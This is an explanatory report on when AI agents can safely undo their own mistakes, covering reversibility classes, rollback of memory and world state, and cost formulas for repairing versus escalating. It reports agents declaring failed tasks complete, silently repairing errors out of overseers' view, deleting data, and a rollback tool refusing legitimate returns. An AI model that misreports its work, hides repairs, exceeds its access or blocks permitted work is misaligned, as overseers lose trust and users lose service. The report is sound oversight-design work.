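# Rollback and reversibility: when an AI agent can safely repair its own mistakes

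## What self-repair, escalation and rollback mean

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a database or an e-mail account, over many steps. Some of its mistakes change things outside the conversation, such as deleting a file, sending a customer the wrong letter or moving money out of an account. The agent can then try to fix the mistake itself (*self-repair*), or it can stop and bring in a person (*escalation*). Which is safer depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo the mistake, and whether anyone could undo a repair that went wrong. *Rollback* means returning a system, the agent's memory, or both to an earlier saved copy. Programmers developed much of the technology for it to protect databases and source code, long before language models existed.

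### Agents and tool calls

Researchers have not settled on one definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's emphasizes control and covers systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, measured by how much work a system does between points of human involvement. That measure is useful here because a long gap gives an agent time to make a mistake, find it and repair it before anyone looks. From here on, "agent" has roughly the meaning it has in *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), which reserves the word for tool-using language models that carry out multi-step plans with visible side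 effects, and so excludes plain chat.

A *tool call* is one request by the agent to a program or service. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a developer message that lists the available tools, what each one does and what syntax it expects. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it instead of to the user. The tool's response is added to the conversation, and the model runs again with that response in view. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn. The model therefore only writes text, and any change outside the conversation is made by the program that receives the call, which may only look up a calendar entry or may delete the whole calendar.

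An agent's mistake can change records outside the conversation. If a chatbot gives a reader the wrong price for a lamp, the shop's price list stays as it was. An agent with access to the shop's database can write the wrong price into the list, and the next customer pays it, even if the agent apologizes in its next message. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call the first kind of failure informational and the second operational. They give two reasons operational failures are harder to handle. An unchecked assumption early in a task carries through into every later step, and an agent that goes ahead despite missing information usually leaves no record of what it did not know, so a person has no point at which to step in.

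Whether someone can reverse an action depends, as Wang and colleagues put it, on whether the things that reversal needs still exist and are within reach. They describe an agent that was trying out a booking service and removed another member from a waiting list. When someone asked the agent to reverse the removal, it answered that it had no way of putting the member back on the list. That member had never dealt with the agent or its user. (Agents have also wiped live company databases; those incidents come up in a later section.)

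### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented case. A shop tells an agent to correct the prices of 40 discontinued products. The agent's database command matches too many rows and changes 400. The agent also edits a configuration file that several of the shop's programs share. The price changes trigger e-mails to customers, and the agent starts issuing refunds to people who paid more than the new prices. Partway through the refunds, it compares the number of changed rows with its instructions and finds the error.

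The database rows and the configuration file look easy to undo because they are inside the shop's own systems, and somebody may well have kept the old versions. The e-mails look hard to undo because they are already in other people's inboxes. The refunds that have gone out also look hard to undo, but the rest won't need undoing if the agent stops in time.

### Four responses, and the difference between asking and telling

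*Self-repair* is an agent's attempt to remove the effects of its mistake without a person's help. A self-repair that nobody hears about is a *silent repair*. *Notification* means telling a person about the mistake and the repair after the repair is done. *Escalation* means stopping and letting a person decide what to do about the mistake before trying to fix anything. The agent can also stop and leave things as they are.

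| Response | Does the agent ask before repairing? | Does a person find out? | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent repair | No | No | The agent resets the prices and carries on |
| Repair, then notify | No | Yes, afterwards | The agent resets the prices, then reports the error and the reset |
| Escalate | Yes | Yes, before any repair | The agent halts the refunds, reports the damage and waits |
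| Stop and leave things | There is no repair to ask about | Only if the agent reports it | The agent halts the refunds and does nothing more |

Stopping, in the last row, has to include stopping any work that the agent itself started, or "leaving things as they are" would let the refunds continue. It differs from escalation, though people often use "stop" for both. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for contact between agents and people, separates the two by having the agent continue, halt or request a human at each step. A request carries the reason, the context and the input that the agent needs. An agent that halts without a request leaves the shop with hundreds of wrong prices and no warning, which may well be worse than a clumsy repair.

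The table's two middle columns cover separate questions that discussions of human oversight often treat as one. Asking first concerns who decides the next action, and telling concerns what people know. An agent must disclose a mistake to ask for a decision about it, but it can also disclose a mistake without asking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by the role left to the user, makes a similar distinction. In its scheme, an approver gets a request when the agent reaches a failure or a high-risk state, whereas an observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. A log does not notify anyone, because somebody has to think of opening it. If the shop's price reset is recorded only in a log, the repair was still silent.

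An agent can also tell the user about an error without fixing it, or fix it without telling them. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for error recovery in agents, therefore records acknowledgment and correction separately. For example, an agent that writes "I changed the wrong products, sorry" but goes on issuing refunds has acknowledged its error without repairing anything.

A notification takes a minute of somebody's attention and doesn't delay the agent, whereas a request for approval can leave it waiting for hours while customers keep buying at the wrong price. OpenAI also mentions, in its discussion of scope, that users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. One solution is to decide in advance which actions need approval. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes such settings for Claude models, where a user can mark an action as always allowed,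 needing approval or blocked. The user can then let the model read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

Designers can also write the decision to ask as a rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this one:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \;\lor\; a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance that the action succeeds, $\tau$ is a confidence threshold, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}}$ is the set of irreversible actions, and $B$ is the most the agent may spend without approval. Any one of the conditions is enough. *A2H* has similar triggers and adds one for an agent that is stuck in a loop or has run out of steps, which can happen when its repairs keep failing.

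The rule covers actions the agent has not yet taken, and its "escalation" includes asking permission before the original action. Escalation after a mistake is narrower, but the rule still applies because a repair consists of further tool calls, each with its own chance of success, cost and degree of reversibility. Resetting 400 prices from a saved copy might pass all three tests. Writing to every customer who received a wrong e-mail would fail the cost test.

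Another reason to ask does not depend on the odds. OpenAI requires its models to work within an agreed scope, which sets the goals the model may pursue, the acceptable side effects and the points at which it must pause. The model must keep to that scope even when a step outside it seems to be in the user's interest. The shop's owner agreed to changes in 40 prices. Restoring the other rows arguably falls within that agreement, since it only returns the owner's data to the state the owner had chosen. One can also argue that the agent never had any business in those rows and has just shown poor judgement about which rows to touch. Either way, the owner has good reason to want to know.

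### Restoration and compensation

People use "undo" for two different results. *Restoration* puts the affected state back exactly as it was. *Compensation* is a further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent of the earlier state. A refund is the standard example. (In the shop the refunds are part of the mistake, so compensating for them would mean asking customers to pay again.)

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into classes from R0 to R4 by how far someone can undo them, and sets three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full and accessible record of the earlier state. Whoever does the restoring must already have the power to write that state back without another person's intervention. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first requirement. In the shop, a wrong price that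 no customer has seen could meet all three if there is a saved copy of the old price, but a wrong price that has gone out in an e-mail fails the third even with a saved copy.

Compensation applies when one of these requirements fails. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken e-mail and cancelling a ticket for a fee. They trace the idea to the *saga*, a pattern from 1980s database research that splits a long operation into steps and pairs each step with another that makes up for it. Some actions have no acceptable compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one. Zhai and colleagues' examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

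A program can check a restoration by comparing the present state with the saved copy, but no comparison can show that a compensation is good enough. A compensation always leaves something behind, such as a fee, a second e-mail or a customer who trusts the shop a little less, and someone has to accept that. Waghmare and Sufi want explicit conditions on what a compensation costs and what it leaves behind, and they warn that a nominal refund or delete operation does not show that all the consequences are bounded. Silent compensation is therefore worse than silent restoration, because the agent has decided for someone else what counts as good enough.

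An interface can blur the difference between reversing an action and compensating for it by offering a single "undo" for everything. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes software designed to avoid this, which lets users roll back the work of agents that operate ordinary applications. The software treats clearing a draft text field as reversible, and sending a cancellation after an erroneous notification as compensation. Before a rollback, the user sees a preview that marks the effects the software cannot compensate for automatically.

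### The agent's memory and the state of the world

After a mistake, one might want to roll back two things. The first is the agent's memory, the text it works from: the task, its earlier tool calls, the tools' replies and its reasoning in between. The second is the state of the world, which in the shop means the rows, the file, the inboxes and the bank accounts. Zhai and colleagues call these the epistemic state and the world state. Software can always roll back the agent's memory by cutting the text off at an earlier point. It can roll back the world state only in part, depending on what the agent did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, explains that payments, messages and records in outside systems often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them.

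"We rolled the agent back" can therefore mean very little. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that deleting a recorded error does not undo the change, and that nothing guarantees that the record is accurate. In the shop, if somebody rolls back only the agent's memory, the agent sees its original instruction as if for the first time, with 400 rows already altered and some refunds already paid, and may well pay those refunds again. If somebody restores only the database, the agent's memory still holds the replies that confirmed 400 updates, and the agent may try to "repair" prices that are already right.

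Rolling back both together avoids that mismatch, but only for the parts of the world that a rollback can reach. The e-mails remain in the inboxes, and the agent no longer has any record of causing them. Unless a separate record survived the rollback, it can't explain the next morning why customers are complaining. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that when one of those records proves wrong, people can find the effects that need compensation.

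The next section examines what makes an agent's action reversible, and the one after it examines how reversibility affects the choice between repairing a mistake and escalating it. The report then covers snapshots and checkpoints, version control and other people's later changes, dry runs and transactional sandboxes, and retries and compensating actions in outside services. After that, it discusses the messages, payments and deletions that none of these methods can undo, and the evidence on how well agents judge what they can undo. The conclusion discusses when an agent may repair its own mistake.

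## What makes an agent's action reversible

The same command can be easy to undo in one setting and impossible to undo in another. If the shop's agent had run its faulty price update on a test copy of the database, somebody could have deleted the copy. On the live database, the same command changes what customers pay. A list of safe and dangerous command names will therefore get many cases wrong.

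Researchers in automated planning, who study how software can find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, build the setting into their definition. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, work with STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems. They call an action $a$ uniformly reversible over a set of states $S$ if there is one sequence of actions $\pi$ such that

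$$\pi[a[s]] = s \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ in which } a \text{ applies}$$

Here $a[s]$ is the state that results from doing $a$ in $s$. Suppose $a$ sets a lamp's price to 5 euros, and $S$ contains only one state, in which the lamp cost 7 euros. Then "set the price to 7" undoes it. If $S$ also contains a state in which the lamp cost 9 euros, no single sequence of actions undoes $a$ in both cases, because both states end at 5 euros and nothing in the result shows which one it came from. Reversing an overwrite therefore requires knowing the old value. Adding 2 euros to a price can be undone from any starting price by subtracting 2 euros.

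Tool calls and repairs don't always do what the agent expects. For actions with several possible outcomes, *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) uses a stricter condition. A plan "strongly reverts" an action if, whatever the outcome, the plan can end only in the earlier state. A restore script that sometimes stops halfway fails this test, unless the agent can always reach the earlier state from the point where the script stopped.

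### The three requirements in the shop

An operator can check whether an action is reversible using Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to write it back, and no outsider affected. The shop's agent caused four kinds of damage, which differ considerably in how well they meet these requirements.

| What the agent changed | Is there a full record of the earlier state? | Can the agent write it back alone? | Is the change still unseen outside the shop? |
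|---|---|---|---|
| Database rows | Only if somebody saved the old prices | Probably, through the account that changed them | Not once the web shop shows the new prices |
| Configuration file | Only if somebody kept the old version | Yes, while it may still edit the file | Probably |
| E-mails to customers | Yes, in the list of sent mail | No | No |
| Refunds already paid | Yes, in the payment records | No | No |

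The record has to contain everything needed to restore the earlier state. A log line that reads "400 rows updated" doesn't contain the old prices, and last night's backup lacks any correct price changes the owner made this morning. The safest time to make the record is just before the call. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while coordinating several agents working on the same data. It splits every tool into three parts: one saves whatever an undo would need, another makes the change, and the third is a script that restores the earlier state. Before a command that deletes a whole database, the saving step copies the structure and all the rows, because nothing can reconstruct them afterwards. The system discards the saved material once the session's changes become final, so it can't undo them after that.

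A mistake may be reversible for one party and not another, because they have different authority. If the agent may edit prices but only the shop's database administrator may restore a backup, the administrator can reverse a pricing mistake and the agent can't. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies a strict standard, counting an effect as reversible only if the runtime, the program that runs the agent, can return a single object to its earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. Deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime doesn't control therefore counts as irreversible, even if the store's owner keeps deleted files for a month. That seems the right standard for self-repair, which by definition excludes outside help. Waghmare and Sufi also require that the agent *already* have the authority. If the agent found the administrator's password and used it to restore the backup,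 that would be a security breach.

The remaining requirement, that nobody outside the shop has seen or acted on the change, is the hardest to check. The web shop shows new prices as soon as the rows change, so restoring the old price doesn't undo the change for any product a customer has already looked at. Products that nobody viewed may still meet the requirement, but the agent would need the visitor logs to identify them, and those logs won't show who saw the prices on a price-comparison site that copied the list. The configuration file raises a similar problem. The programs that share it belong to the shop, but if one of them has already booked couriers using the wrong setting, the courier company has acted on the change.

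### Classes R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a default for how much the agent may do by itself in each of their five classes. The shop examples are only illustrations.

| Class | Criterion | Default policy | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes, within a declared boundary | Act | Reading the price list |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
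| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget that someone approved in advance | Booking a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort; also any change to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask each time | Changing who may log in |
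| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously | E-mailing customers |

In every class, the default requires the agent to tell someone about a change, even an R1 change, which it can undo exactly. The agent may take an R4 action if a person explicitly authorizes it.

A class describes a call that succeeds as requested, in a declared environment, for a particular actor, so it doesn't cover a tool that malfunctions. In the shop, the database did exactly what the command requested, so the call is classed as a 400-row update, whatever the agent had intended. A call with several effects gets the highest class among them, and a call that the software doesn't recognize gets R4.

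R3, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge, awkwardly combines actions that are hard to recover from with every change to access or availability, however easy to reverse. An agent that gives a colleague access by mistake and revokes it a second later has still performed an R3 action. This makes some sense, because the colleague may have copied something during that second, but it means that the class reflects both how hard an action is to undo and how dangerous it is.

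### Arguments and saved copies

The same database query tool can count the lamps in stock or delete all their records. Waghmare and Sufi keep a registry of real tools and give each tool the class of its broadest effect. Ordered rules then lower the class for particular arguments, and the first matching rule applies. For example, a file-editing tool drops to a lower class when the call only requests a preview. A call with missing or unexpected arguments keeps the higher class.

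A rule that lowers an action's class should match only a narrow form known to be harmless, not every action that lacks an alarming keyword. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading, may still call a function that writes. The registry's software returned the declared class in all 738 checks of such rules. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules, but not whether the rules are right.

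Context can also raise an action's class. After the agent has read data in a session, the software treats any call that could send information outside as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

An operator can lower a call's class to R1 by arranging to save the earlier state first. The operator declares what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The deployment must confirm the saved copy before the call runs, and if the copy fails, the call returns to its original class. The audit record must include a reference to the copy. A copy of a private file can't lower the class of a payment, a disclosure, a change to another file, or an automatic process that editing that file sets off. The classification software only checks that someone made the declaration and confirmed the copy. The operator is responsible for making the backup and finding out what else the call affects.

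In the shop example, the agent expects to change 40 products, so it saves 40 old prices. The command changes 400 products, leaving 360 with no saved price. A copy protects against a mistake only if it covers everything the command changes. Here, the agent could have saved the whole price table or used the command's own filter to choose which prices to save.

### Zhai and colleagues' four classes

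Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes, which they developed to decide what an agent should do when the user changes the instructions halfway through a task, rather than when the agent makes a mistake. An *idempotent* action, such as reading a file, doesn't modify the world. A *reversible* action, such as creating a file, has an exact inverse. An action without an exact inverse is *compensable* if an acceptable and affordable compensation exists, and *irreversible* otherwise.

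In most technical writing, an "idempotent" action has the same effect when repeated as when done once. Zhai and colleagues' own formula expresses this meaning. Setting a price to 5 euros satisfies the formula but still changes the price, so a tool documented as "idempotent" isn't necessarily harmless.

The two schemes classify sent e-mail differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 because nobody can take back what the recipient has read. They differ over whose acceptance counts. Zhai and colleagues look at whether the result would satisfy the user's revised request, and an invitation that said "indoor dinner" does become acceptable after a second message that says "outdoor barbecue". But a correction achieves almost nothing if the agent has sent one customer's address to another. A rule for unsupervised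 repair has to cover both e-mails without close inspection of their contents, so R4 is the safer default.

From the classes Zhai and colleagues derive what they call the irreversibility cost principle. If an action conflicts with the new instructions, undoing it costs nothing for the idempotent class and usually little for the reversible class. For the compensable class some cost is unavoidable, and for the irreversible class no plan can fully satisfy the new instructions. The proof is short, since each case follows from the definitions, but the consequence is worth having: a more capable model can't lower these costs after the action. Only different tools can, for instance ones that postpone the irreversible step or offer a cancellation. They also define a task's reversibility ratio:

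$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{available tools that are idempotent or reversible}}{\text{all available tools}}$$

However, this ratio counts tools rather than calls, so an agent with nine reading tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.9 even if it makes a payment at every other step.

Zhai and colleagues tested a rollback rule in StreamBench, a set of simulated event-planning, travel and publishing tasks of 12 to 15 steps. Just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the user gives new instructions that contradict it. The rule finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes or compensates everything from there on, and keeps the earlier work. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and a separate copy of the model as the judge, the rule scored an average of 3.07 out of 5, against 3.17 for undoing everything and restarting. It discarded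 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for a restart. The simulated tools came with their classes already labeled, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone can assign those labels correctly.

### POLAR and the search for a way back

Instead of attaching a class to each tool, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have software look for a way back before each call that changes something. A person first writes down how the tools in a domain relate to one another. One tool may exactly invert another. A tool may be able to reverse its own effect while some condition holds. One tool may partly compensate for another at a named loss, such as a fee. A tool may also use up something irreplaceable, or it may have an effect outside the system. Before the agent's proposed calls run, the software goes through them from last to first, looks for an undo step for each, and checks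 the conditions against the current state of the database. The result is a candidate sequence of undo steps, with the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

An exact inverse scores $w$, the confidence that the person assigned to it. A compensation scores $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the size of the loss. Irreplaceable uses and outside effects score zero. If the software finds no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it refuses the call. In the shop, a price update that scores 0.99 on its own would score zero if proposed together with a customer e-mail.

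The method requires whoever writes the relations to be precise. In the airline domain, no tool is an exact inverse of another, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number and is therefore only a compensation. Each refusal also includes the step that blocked it, which a reviewer can inspect.

The results are mixed. Kang and colleagues tested six fairly small models on a customer-service benchmark with simulated users, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. Mean reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. In the airline domain, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the two strongest scored lower. Rewards in retail mostly fell, and the software often refused legitimate requests for returns and exchanges there because they have effects outside the system. A version that recognized only exact inverses raised one model's airline reward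 by 0.087, about the same as the full version's 0.080. Since the airline domain has no exact inverses, that version refused nearly everything. The gain may therefore come from refusing actions, and searching for undo sequences may have added nothing. The software also never carried out the undo sequences it found.

Deriving the answer also still depends on human judgement, because a person has to judge the relations instead of the class. If the person records that a price update is reversible but forgets that it triggers e-mails, the software will conclude that the update can be undone and approve the call. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, partly guards against this kind of overclaiming. It sets a tool's level according to the least reversible kind of effect the tool may have. A tool can be declared less reversible than that but not more, and the system refuses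 to start if a tool breaks this rule. It would still miss a trigger that nobody listed among the effects.

### What happens when people label real tools

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools that 20 server programs offer to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. They label 333 tools R0, meaning they change nothing. Of the other 203, 31 are R1, 18 are R2, 39 are R3 and 115 are R4. By these labels, fewer than one in six state-changing tools allow exact restoration.

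Agents don't use all tools equally often, so most of their calls may be harmless even if most of the tools that can change anything have no reliable undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made that classification, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where going back to an earlier version is easy.

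The protocol already lets a tool's developer attach four yes-or-no safety hints. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), they cover whether a tool modifies anything, whether the modification is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool reaches an "open world" of outside parties. The last hint depends most on where the tool runs, since "outside" may mean beyond one machine or beyond a company's network. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes, with read-only tools as R0, open-world tools as R4, and the rest as R1 if non-destructive or R3 if destructive. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 got a different class from the hints than from the registry.

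Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because no combination of hints produces R2. In 85 of the 118 mismatches, the hints gave a higher class than the registry label, which mostly leads to unnecessary approvals. The other 33, where the hints gave a lower class, are more worrying and include ten tools hinted as read-only but labeled R4 in the registry. For 61 tools, the difference changes whether the agent needs approval.

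Many tools give no usable hint. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints on 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry. They found that 26.0% had none, and only 12.9% had a meaningful answer on destructiveness, because that hint doesn't apply to read-only tools. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, all with every hint filled in. Without that publisher, 47.2% had no hints. Trofimov and Novikov also object to placing actions on a single scale of reversibility. A repair has to account for both repetition and order. Deleting a record twice has the same result as deleting it once, but it matters whether the deletion comes before or after somebody else's edit. Increments to a counter can happen in any order, but repeating one changes the total.

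The registry's labels are drafts, and the one check on them was weak. Sufi, one of the two coauthors, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. An AI system had helped draft the registry, and 139 of the ratings were AI proposals that Sufi approved in batches. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. As Waghmare and Sufi say, this comparison does not estimate the registry's accuracy, and nobody else rated the tools independently.

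The disagreement is greatest in R1, the only class in which an agent may change something first and report afterwards. Of the 31 tools with that label, the review left one in R1 and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to assumptions about whether outsiders might see the change, who can carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. The first two are the requirements that an operator can judge only in a particular setting. A general R1 label for a tool is therefore close to a guess, and an operator should check the requirements locally before relying on it.

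### Closing a browser tab

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some recovery claims directly, including several about files, Git and databases. Their browser test shows most clearly how much the setting matters. They typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab, and tried to get the text back in Chromium 158, Firefox 160 and Safari 18.5. They varied how the page stored the draft and how they reopened the page.

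| How the page keeps the draft | Opening the address afresh, all three browsers | Restoring the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Restoring the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Nothing | Full text | Nothing |
| Plain text box, saved for the tab's session | Nothing | Full text | Nothing |
| Plain text box, saved locally after every input | Full text | Full text | Full text |
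| Plain text box, saved locally after the first edit only | First edit | Full text | First edit |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Whether closing a tab loses unsaved text depends on the browser and the page. Firefox recovers text typed into plain text boxes when the tab is restored, but Safari does not. If the page uses a rich-text editor that saves nothing, the text is lost in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Restarting the whole browser instead of restoring the tab also lost unsaved text in Chromium and Firefox. The registry labels closing a tab R3 and Sufi's review rated closing the browser R4, but neither rating seems right for a page that saves every input.

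Each result rests on two short drafts, each tried twice, and Waghmare and Sufi operated Safari differently from the other browsers, so the test doesn't show that the browser alone causes the difference. It also covers only two ways of reopening a page in Safari. Still, an agent that closes a tab by mistake can't tell from the command's name which row of the table applies. It would have to know how the page stores drafts, or copy the text out before closing the tab.

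### Changes that send notifications

The shop's agent only changed rows in a database, and the shop's own software sent the e-mails. Under Waghmare and Sufi's convention, deliberately delivering content to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, but a change that merely happens to send a notification takes the class of the change itself. A price update with a saved copy could then pass as R1, and the agent would go ahead and report afterwards, when hundreds of customers might already have read the wrong price. Waghmare and Sufi concede that someone who counts the notifications would choose a higher class, and that the boundary needs clearer guidance. Their rule about saved copies is stricter. A copy can't lower the class of automatic processes that the change sets off, so an operator who knows about the e-mails can't cite a backup of the rows to put the e-mails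 in a lower class.

The convention is practical because editing a shared document, moving a meeting and closing a support ticket all notify somebody, and if each were R4, the agent would need a person's approval for most of its office work. *L3M* has a separate level for these cases, "agent-reversible", in which the system can restore the agent's own state although other people may already have seen the effect.

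The argument against the convention is that recipients may act on a change before the agent reverses it. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has already acted on it. The withdrawal succeeds, but the agent can't undo the supplier's action with any further call. They call this *phantom compensation*. The only dependable remedy is to control whether and when outsiders see the change. That isn't always possible, since an agent negotiating for a user can't learn the other side's answer without making an offer.

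The content of the notification seems to matter more than whether the agent meant to send it. "Somebody edited this page" gives a reader little to act on, whereas an e-mail that quotes a price can prompt a purchase. The repair can also make things worse. If the shop's software e-mails customers whenever a price changes, restoring the old prices sends the same customers a second round of e-mails.

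Whoever runs the shop can change this by having the mail program hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. An agent that notices its error in that time can delete the e-mails before they leave the shop and restore the rows with the mail trigger switched off. After the ten minutes the e-mails are R4, although the agent's command was the same.

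## How a way back changes the choice between repairing and escalating

When the shop's agent finds that it has changed 400 prices instead of 40, it can reset the other 360 itself or ask the owner first. Asking always takes some of the owner's time. Resetting is usually less of a burden, but a botched reset can do more damage than the original error. (A later section reports how often agents' repairs do further harm.) A saved copy of the prices limits the damage from a botched reset, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how reliably the agent must be able to restore that copy.

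### A cost formula

The formula and its numbers are only an illustration. Every cost is in minutes of people's work. Escalating costs $E$, which covers reading the agent's message, understanding the damage and deciding what to do. A repair attempt costs $a$ and succeeds with probability $p$. If it fails, there is a probability $r$ that the agent notices and undoes the attempt, at a cost of $s$, and then escalates after all. Otherwise the failed repair stays in place and causes a loss $L$. The expected cost of repairing is

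$$C_{\text{repair}} = a + (1-p)\,\big[\,r(s+E) + (1-r)L\,\big]$$

and the agent should repair only if this is less than $E$.

Suppose $E = 30$, $a = 1$, $p = 0.9$, $s = 2$ and $L = 5{,}000$ minutes, or about two weeks of full-time work correcting prices and answering customers. With no way back, $r = 0$ and repairing takes $1 + 0.1 \times 5{,}000 = 501$ minutes on average.

| Chance $r$ that the agent notices and undoes a failed repair | Expected cost of repairing if $p = 0.9$ | Success chance $p$ above which repairing is cheaper than asking |
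|---|---|---|
| 0 | 501 minutes | 99.4% |
| 0.9 | 54 minutes | 94.5% |
| 0.99 | 9 minutes | 64.5% |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 9.4% |

An undo that works nine times out of ten cuts the expected time lost to repairing by almost 90%, but asking still takes less time. The break-even point is near $r = 0.95$, though it depends on the size of the loss. If $L$ were ten times larger, the expected time lost to repairing would be 54 minutes even at $r = 0.99$.

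The right-hand column gives reason to doubt escalation rules that use a fixed confidence threshold, such as the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. An agent that can perfectly undo a repair can reasonably try one that will probably fail, but an agent with no undo needs to be almost certain the repair will work.

A good saved copy isn't enough to make $r$ high, because the agent also has to notice that the repair failed. If the copy restores correctly 99% of the time but the agent notices only 90% of failures, $r$ is about 0.89. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a mistake that would have been trivial to reverse if anyone had noticed it. An agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds applications, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. Nothing caught the error before publication, and more than 170 applications went out with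 it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

Agents that operate web browsers are often poor at noticing failures. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested them on deliberately altered websites. Four of the six agents that read pages as text ended nearly every run on an altered site by declaring the task complete, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a fake success message and finished without checking the order's status.

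### Harm that grows during the wait

So far the formula leaves out damage that grows while the owner decides. In the shop, refunds keep going out. Suppose the owner takes an hour to reply and each minute of waiting adds a minute of work. Escalating then takes 90 minutes of work, and repairing at $r = 0.9$ takes about 59. The 59 minutes include the wait that usually follows a failed repair. Repairing now takes less work than escalating.

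The agent can do better than either option by stopping the refunds, which takes a minute, and then asking, for a total of 31 minutes. Containment removes the urgency without requiring the agent to get the repair right. It should come first even if the agent then makes the repair itself, because it leaves less to repair.

Containment has limits, though. Pausing refunds that the agent started is easy to reverse and well within its task. Taking the whole web shop offline would stop customers from seeing wrong prices, but it would lose sales, and Waghmare and Sufi put any change to availability in R3, where the agent must ask each time. An agent could easily describe a drastic step as containment, so an operator should list in advance what the agent may pause.

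The burden of asking isn't fixed either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, and it counts separately the interruption, the time the person takes to answer, and each period in which a task stays unfinished. An agent with other work to do may gain by asking early, because it can continue while the question waits. But each question may delay another agent's, so no rule that scores each agent separately gives the best order for answering. The model covers missing information, not mistakes, and assumes the person answers correctly. The formula above makes much the same assumption, which makes escalation look better than it is, because a hurried owner can also choose the wrong backup.

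### The economics of irreversible choices

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) study a similar choice in economics, when to go ahead with a project that nobody can reverse, such as developing wild land. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If people will learn more about the forest's value later, preserving it for now keeps both choices open. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. The gain in expected value from waiting, compared with the best choice available today, is called the *quasi-option value*.

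The same calculation applies to the shop. Suppose last night's backup is the only record of the old prices, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the owner entered some correct new prices this morning. Restoring the backup over the current table would destroy those entries, and replacing them would take 600 minutes, so restoring immediately adds an average of 60 minutes of work. Asking first takes 30 minutes, plus 40 minutes of careful merging in the one case in ten, for an average of 34 minutes. The quasi-option value of asking is the difference, 26 minutes.

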